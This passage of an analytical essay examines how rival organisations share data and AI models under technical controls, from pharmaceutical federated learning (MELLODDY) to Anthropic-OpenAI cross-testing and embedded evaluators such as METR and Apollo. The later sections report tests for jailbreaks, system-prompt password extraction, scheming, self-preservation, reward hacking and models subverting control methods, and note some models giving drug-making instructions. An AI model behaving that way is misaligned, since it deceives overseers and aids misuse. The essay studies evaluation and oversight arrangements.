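Trip recorders encouraged shippers to own trucks by making it easier to supervise drivers who do more than drive. Many shippers want drivers to unload and sort goods too, and a driver with both jobs can linger over one and then speed to make up the time. A recorder shows how the driver divides the day. Shippers' own fleets suit this mixed work because a shipper can keep its own truck waiting at the loading dock without renegotiating with anyone. The effect was clear for packaged food and mixed cargo but absent for raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely handle.

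Real-time systems can supervise drivers too, but they also help dispatchers find a load for the return trip. Trucking firms gain more from this than shippers do, because they know many customers and keep the profit from a full truck. Better coordination therefore made hiring a truck more attractive to shippers, and this outweighed the incentive that better supervision gave them to own trucks.

Baker and Hubbard also tried a stricter test of causation. It used factors that influenced adoption but should not have affected ownership directly, such as how many miles trucks drove outside their home state. The test confirmed that real-time systems moved work towards trucking firms, but it was too imprecise to separate the effect of supervision from that of coordination.

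For AI labs, this means that better monitoring could make a joint venture either more or less attractive. A tool that verified each researcher's effort would make a jointly owned laboratory easier to run, while a standard enclave that let testers switch easily between developers' models would favour contracts.

### How rivals can train one model on separate data

Competitors have used technical controls most ambitiously in drug discovery. From 2019 to 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, trained models together in a project called MELLODDY. The models predict the results of laboratory tests on small molecules, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Each company treated its decades of test results as trade secrets because it had not yet patented most of the compounds.

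The project used federated learning, a method of training a shared model on data that never leave their owners. As Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain, each company starts with the same model and runs it on a batch of its own data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the errors. The companies send only these gradients to a central server, which combines them and returns the result. If *W* stands for the weights, *g*₁ to *g*₁₀ for the ten gradients and *r* for the size of the step, each round computes

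*W*(new) = *W*(old) − *r*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀).

Even if a company keeps its data in-house, the gradients it shares can leak information about that data. An attacker who sees one company's gradient can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's data. This could reveal which drugs the company is working on.

MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, which lets a server add up numbers it cannot read. Suppose three companies want to add 5, 3 and 4. The first and second agree on a secret random number, say 70, the first and third agree on 20, and the second and third agree on 50. In each pair, one company adds the number and the other subtracts it:

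- the first sends 5 + 70 + 20 = 95
- the second sends 3 − 70 + 50 = −17
- the third sends 4 − 20 − 50 = −66

Each message looks random, but the three add up to 12, the correct total. MELLODDY's companies added another secret number that only they could remove, so the server couldn't read the total either.

All ten companies trained the model's common "trunk", which learned general patterns in molecules. Each company also trained a private "head", which turned those patterns into predictions for its own tests. The head never left the company's account, so the company didn't have to reveal even what it was testing for.

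### What the ten companies gained

The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), covers more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules. Every company's models improved. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% in sorting active molecules from inactive ones and 2% in estimating how active they were.

These percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the shared training closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that the companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 at sorting molecules, and calls the improvements modest. A company that started at 0.7 would have closed 4% of the 0.3 gap, reaching about 0.712.

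The models also made confident predictions for a wider range of molecules, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review. Gains were markedly larger for tests of a drug's safety and how the body processes it. Adding more data continued to improve the models, but with diminishing returns.

### What MELLODDY still needed people and contracts for

MELLODDY was a public-private research project with 17 partners, not a jointly owned company. Its budget was €18.4 million. The drug companies contributed €10 million, the chipmaker Nvidia contributed €120,000, and public grants supplied the rest, according to World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*. The EU programme that succeeded the project's funder requires partners to sign a grant agreement and a consortium agreement among themselves (IHI, 2022).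 MELLODDY's partners were probably bound by similar agreements.

Owkin, a French AI company, coordinated the project and managed the central account that combined the gradients. Each drug company controlled its own account, and nobody else could log in, even to fix a fault. An outside firm audited the security of the whole platform, and every company's experts had to approve it before use. After that, at least three drug companies had to review each change to the code. These rules gave the partners some of the approval powers of a joint venture's board without joint ownership.

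The companies also needed legal agreements to supplement secure aggregation. A company could still learn that one of the others had a certain compound in its data, but not which one. If a company left and the traces of that compound disappeared from the next total, the others would know that the compound had been in its data. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. Their security analysis also assumed that no company would submit false data, because the code was audited and a saboteur would harm its own model most.

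García-Canal and colleagues argued that partners need a joint venture when they cannot easily divide the proceeds. MELLODDY mostly avoided this problem because it had no joint product to sell. Each company took home the shared trunk of the model with its own private head. *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (Borfitz, 2019) reports that the companies were free to use the predictions.

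Some participants nonetheless thought the result was unfair. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, said that companies that contributed a lot of data got little out, while those that contributed little got more (Amsen, 2026, *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*). The privacy controls make this hard to correct because they hide what each company contributed.

The standard way to credit contributors is the Shapley value, which averages how much each partner adds to every possible combination of the others. Ten companies can form 1,023 combinations, and each would need its own training run. MELLODDY's runs took at least 34 hours, so doing them all one after another would take about four years. A joint venture could use a cruder method and negotiate each partner's share at the start. In this respect, the technology that prevented copying left the partners with more reason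 to want joint ownership.

Oldenhof and colleagues write that no pharmaceutical company was willing to share its data with another. A joint venture holding all ten collections would have required such sharing, so without federated learning, each company would almost certainly have trained its models alone. Drug companies do share raw data when less is at stake. In another European project, eTRANSAFE, they pooled over 10,000 drug-safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

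The partners considered a more permanent organisation to follow the research project. Their final report to the EU, CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, says they planned a "service-for-fee vehicle" to sell the technology to the rest of the industry. Unlike the three-year research project, a business with paying customers would have to decide who owns what.

### Later projects in medicine and banking

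Drug companies have since tried several other arrangements. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through its TuneLab platform if they let Lilly train those models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Amsen reports that only about 50 had passed Lilly's interviews by April 2026. In the AI Structural Biology Network, several drug companies use federated learning to train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how small molecules attach to them. Amsen gives no results for the network.

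Banks have tested the same method against fraud. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, announced in September 2025 that it had run trials with 13 financial institutions. A model trained across the institutions was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, so they show little about whether banks would trust the system with real customers' records.

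| Project | Was a joint venture realistic? | What the partners contribute | Who runs the system | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Unlikely, since nobody would pool data | Gradients from secret test results | Owkin and the drug companies | Each company gets its own model |
| TuneLab | Unlikely, with dozens of partners | Training on their data | Eli Lilly | Lilly keeps the models and partners use them |
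| AI Structural Biology Network | Hardly needed for a public model | Training on secret protein structures | Apheris, a software company | The public, according to Amsen |
| Swift trials | It already existed | Training on artificial transactions | Swift | Swift and the banks |

Swift is a cooperative owned by its member banks, so its trials added technical controls to joint ownership instead of replacing it. Banks that own Swift together may still be unwilling to share customer records with one another, and privacy law often forbids it. TuneLab is closer to what a frontier lab might do, because Lilly keeps the models and decides by contract who may use them. But Lilly mainly sells drugs, so it can let others use its models without giving away its main product.

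Some drug researchers now doubt that the technology is worth the effort. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this. AI labs could do the same with some safety tests, but not with test questions that must stay secret to be useful.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

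Federated learning protects each participant's data but gives every participant the model. This suited the drug companies, whose secrets were in their data, but a frontier lab's main product is the model. A developer that sent its model to a rival for training on the rival's data would be giving away the weights. Labs would still need an API or an enclave to test or study a finished model. MELLODDY's outside audit and shared review of code changes would be useful there too.

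The method would suit labs better if they wanted to build something new from their private records. For example, several labs could together train a small model to detect users trying to build weapons or distil a model through thousands of accounts. Each lab sees only its own part of such a campaign, much as each bank sees only some of a fraudster's payments. The labs would share the detector but keep their users' conversations private.

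Two labs could not safely use secure aggregation on their own, because it hides a partner's gradient only by combining it with those of other partners. In MELLODDY, a company that subtracted its own gradient from the total was left with the sum of nine others. A lab with only one partner would be left with that partner's gradient, the kind of information from which an attacker could identify drug compounds with over 90% accuracy. Adding a third lab would solve this only as long as no two labs combined their gradients to work out the third's.

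## Which safeguards have AI labs chosen?

Frontier labs have tested each other's released models through APIs and given much deeper access to outside evaluators that don't sell a competing model. None has announced a safety research company jointly owned with a rival, or a shared training project like MELLODDY.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other in 2025

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI (2025) reported in August that it used Anthropic's public API. Both labs relaxed some of the models' external safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* describes these safeguards as safety filters.

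In one of OpenAI's tests, the tester hid a password in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for an acrostic poem that spelled out the password, and Opus 4 wrote one that spelled "mushroom" instead. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on this test.

The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more facts. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its supervisors. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall in those tests, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

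Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

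The results are a poor basis for ranking the two labs' models. OpenAI's staff had written some of the prompts to exploit weaknesses in particular models, then replayed them unchanged on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both labs also deliberately made the conditions difficult, so the results don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

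The labs had little need of joint ownership for a short test like this, with public results. Each lab brought finished tests, worked separately and published what it found. Any customer could already query the same models, so the main thing the labs gave each other was relaxed safeguards. Their test questions were more exposed, because each lab sent its prompts to the other's servers. But OpenAI had based its password test on published research and had already reported its own models' scores on it, so it probably lost little.

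Each lab did learn what the other tests for. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's tests covered less conventional subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and called those tests valuable. A lab that considered its choice of tests a trade secret would have objected to this, but both labs chose to publish.

### When Anthropic cut off another team

Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew a different OpenAI team's access to Claude. SQ Magazine attributes the withdrawal to violations of Anthropic's terms of service, and OpenAI said it was unrelated to the joint tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both wanted to extend the testing. Carlini had earlier led the research that recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models through the API.

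If the events were unrelated, they show an advantage of API access over a joint venture. A developer can cut off one team's account and leave another's open, so a commercial dispute need not end the safety work. Partners in a joint venture would find it harder to keep such a dispute from reaching the board.

### The agreement that the labs abandoned

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says each lab would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Each also promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

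If both labs kept that promise, neither could train on what it had seen, but the developer would also lose the evidence in its log, and the tester would have no transcripts to support a disputed finding. The labs could have left one sealed copy with a third party, to be opened only in a dispute.

The talks reached the contract stage before the labs abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast summary that Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes. Ehsan suggests three possible reasons, all of them guesses:

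- the tester could distil the developer's model
- the tester would learn where the model's safeguards fail
- a written warning from the tester could make the developer liable for any later harm

Distillation seems the least likely of these, because the agreement covered only models already on sale. The second guess is more plausible, because a rival's best safety staff would produce an organised list of a model's weaknesses, which ordinary customers rarely do.

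Liability is also a concern. Elon Musk proposed something similar at a conference and said "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. But a warning from any outside evaluator creates the same written record, and both labs invited evaluators in later that year. Liability could still explain the difference if the labs expected a rival to be quicker to give a warning, since that might win it customers.

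Neither an access control nor a joint venture would reduce that liability, and the joint venture's board minutes would be one more record of the warning. If liability ended the talks, their failure is weak evidence about how well technical controls prevent copying.

### Deeper access for outside evaluators

While the labs offered each other only commercial models, developers gave much more to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer approved what METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report.

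Some evaluators wanted to go further and work inside the labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before release, and much of the risk depends on how well the developer monitors that use.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give a team such as METR's ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that this had begun. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

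Publication was harder to agree on than access. Two days before the announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that, under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

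METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

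Readers of that assessment therefore know how much is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The protocols also provide for a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

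Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study whether training gives models a reason to subvert the methods used to control them, whether they do so in tests or in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

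In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the investigations and considers the four partners credible.

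### Is this hierarchy without equity?

The METR team at Anthropic works in the company's offices and on its equipment, as employees would. But the arrangement is not a hierarchy, because neither organization has authority over the other's decisions, such as what METR concludes or when Anthropic releases a model.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

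Embedding is therefore more like a contract with unusually close monitoring than like hierarchy. The evaluators can inspect the lab's work, and the lab can watch what they do on its equipment, but the lab keeps the residual control rights. If METR wanted to run an experiment the agreement did not mention, Anthropic would decide whether to allow it.

Equity would make such an arrangement worse. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In a joint venture, a share of the profits discourages a partner from harming the business, but an evaluator sometimes has to report findings that harm the developer. If an honest report would lower a developer's value by $1 billion, an evaluator with a 1% stake would lose $10 million by publishing it. A joint venture that tested its parents' models would have a similar problem, because each parent would have a seat on the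 board that decided what to publish.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids one conflict of interest by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR still needs the labs' cooperation. The threat of losing access gives it a strong reason to protect their secrets, but could also make it reluctant to criticise them.

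The labs' main safeguard in these cases was their choice of partner. In the earlier worked example, the expected loss on weights worth $100 million was $5 million when a rival worked through an enclave. Suppose an evaluator with no product to sell has a motive of only 0.02. Even if it could take almost anything, with an ability of 0.9, the expected loss would be

0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = $1.8 million.

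A trusted evaluator with nearly full access could thus pose a smaller risk than a rival working through an enclave. The figures are invented, and the comparison reverses once the evaluator's motive rises above about 0.056. This could easily happen if one of its staff hoped for a job at a rival lab, which is one reason for OpenAI's cooling-off periods. METR also works inside both labs, so it has to keep what its staff learn at one lab from reaching the other.

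Choosing a trusted evaluator works well for inspection but doesn't bring the two labs' researchers together. Anthropic's redactions keep rivals from seeing useful findings about its research, including any that would help them make their own models safer.

### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

Labs also share warnings without sharing models. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

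Warnings are easier to share than models. A lab that describes a new jailbreak gives away little that would help a rival build a better product, and every member can use the warning at once. The main difficulty is free-riding, where a lab can read everyone else's warnings but stay silent about its own failures. Access controls can't prevent this because they can't make a lab report what it knows.

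The three largest labs want closer cooperation. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The labs also plan a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

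SAFA could resemble a joint venture in being a separate organisation that rivals set up and run together. But a standards body doesn't need to own a model, and it may have no profits to share. Its strongest penalty might be to expel a member or declare that that member's models fail the standard. This would be a serious threat if customers or insurers insisted on SAFA's approval.

Even so, expulsion would deter copying less effectively than a joint venture with valuable business of its own. A joint venture can lose value because of a partner's misuse even if nobody proves who was responsible, but a standards body would need proof before expelling anyone. If expulsion would cost a cheating lab *E*, cheating pays whenever

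*g* > *p*(*D* + *E*).

In the first example, where misuse was worth $100 million and the chance of proof was 10%, expulsion would have to cost more than $700 million, on top of the damages, to deter cheating. In the joint venture, where cheating cost the tester half of any lost value, a loss of just over $140 million would be enough.

### How the arrangements compare

| Case | What the labs shared | Technical control | Contract | People involved | Equity tie |
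|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Answers from released models | Public API with some safeguards relaxed | Terms not public | Each lab's own researchers | None between the labs |
| Proposed agreement, 2026 | Would have been the same | API access to commercial models only | Binding, with no retention of data, but abandoned | Both labs and their lawyers | None between the labs, but Microsoft had invested in both |
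| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal tools and confidential information | Company equipment and workspace | METR publishes and Anthropic can redact | Six METR staff | None, because Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no stake |
| Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 | Evidence from training, tests and internal use, within agreed scopes | Secure on-site environment | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Four organisations | None reported, and assessors disclose conflicts |
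| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about threats and weaknesses | None needed for models | Agreement among members | Members' staff | None through the forum |

Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its investments are not the kind of equity tie that the theory describes. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and reports that Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft would therefore prefer that neither lab harm the other. But OpenAI owns no part of Anthropic, so it would lose nothing directly if its misconduct made Anthropic less valuable.

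Google has invested in its rival Anthropic, but the best-documented case of labs testing each other's models involved Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no stake in each other. This one case is consistent with the prediction that a contract is enough for a short test of finished models, though it doesn't prove it.

### Why is there no joint venture?

The absence of joint ventures is weak evidence that technical controls have replaced them, because these labs may not have wanted joint ventures even without the controls.

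That seems likely for the tests between Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither lab exposed much that a customer couldn't already see. Oxley and Sampson found that direct rivals often keep an alliance narrow. Narrow cooperation needs less protection of any kind. A year after the first tests, the labs were still discussing only commercial models and showed no sign of moving towards deeper access.

Embedded evaluators are also poor examples of access controls replacing joint ownership. A developer had little reason to form a joint venture with METR, and if it hadn't embedded evaluators, it would more likely have assessed the risks itself or asked METR to rely on an API.

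Legal caution may have discouraged some cooperation, although joint safety tests are probably lawful. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how four consumers used the labs' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Lawyers who read the complaint would advise more care with joint projects. But the suit dates from September 2026, probably too late to have ended the talks on mutual testing.

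The labs may also not want to share much. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that both companies were preparing to go public, partly through the same banks. Executives at each pressed their advisers for insight into the other's plans, and some banks set up internal barriers between the teams serving the two companies. In the terms of the worked example, each lab had a strong motive to use a rival's secrets and good reason to expect the same of the other.

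The evidence that access controls can replace joint ownership would be stronger if two labs had seriously considered a joint company, chosen an enclave or a secure room instead, and still shared something valuable. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot came closest technically, but neither tester was a rival. If a rival tested an unreleased model under similar protection, it would show that controls can lead competitors to share more than they already sell.
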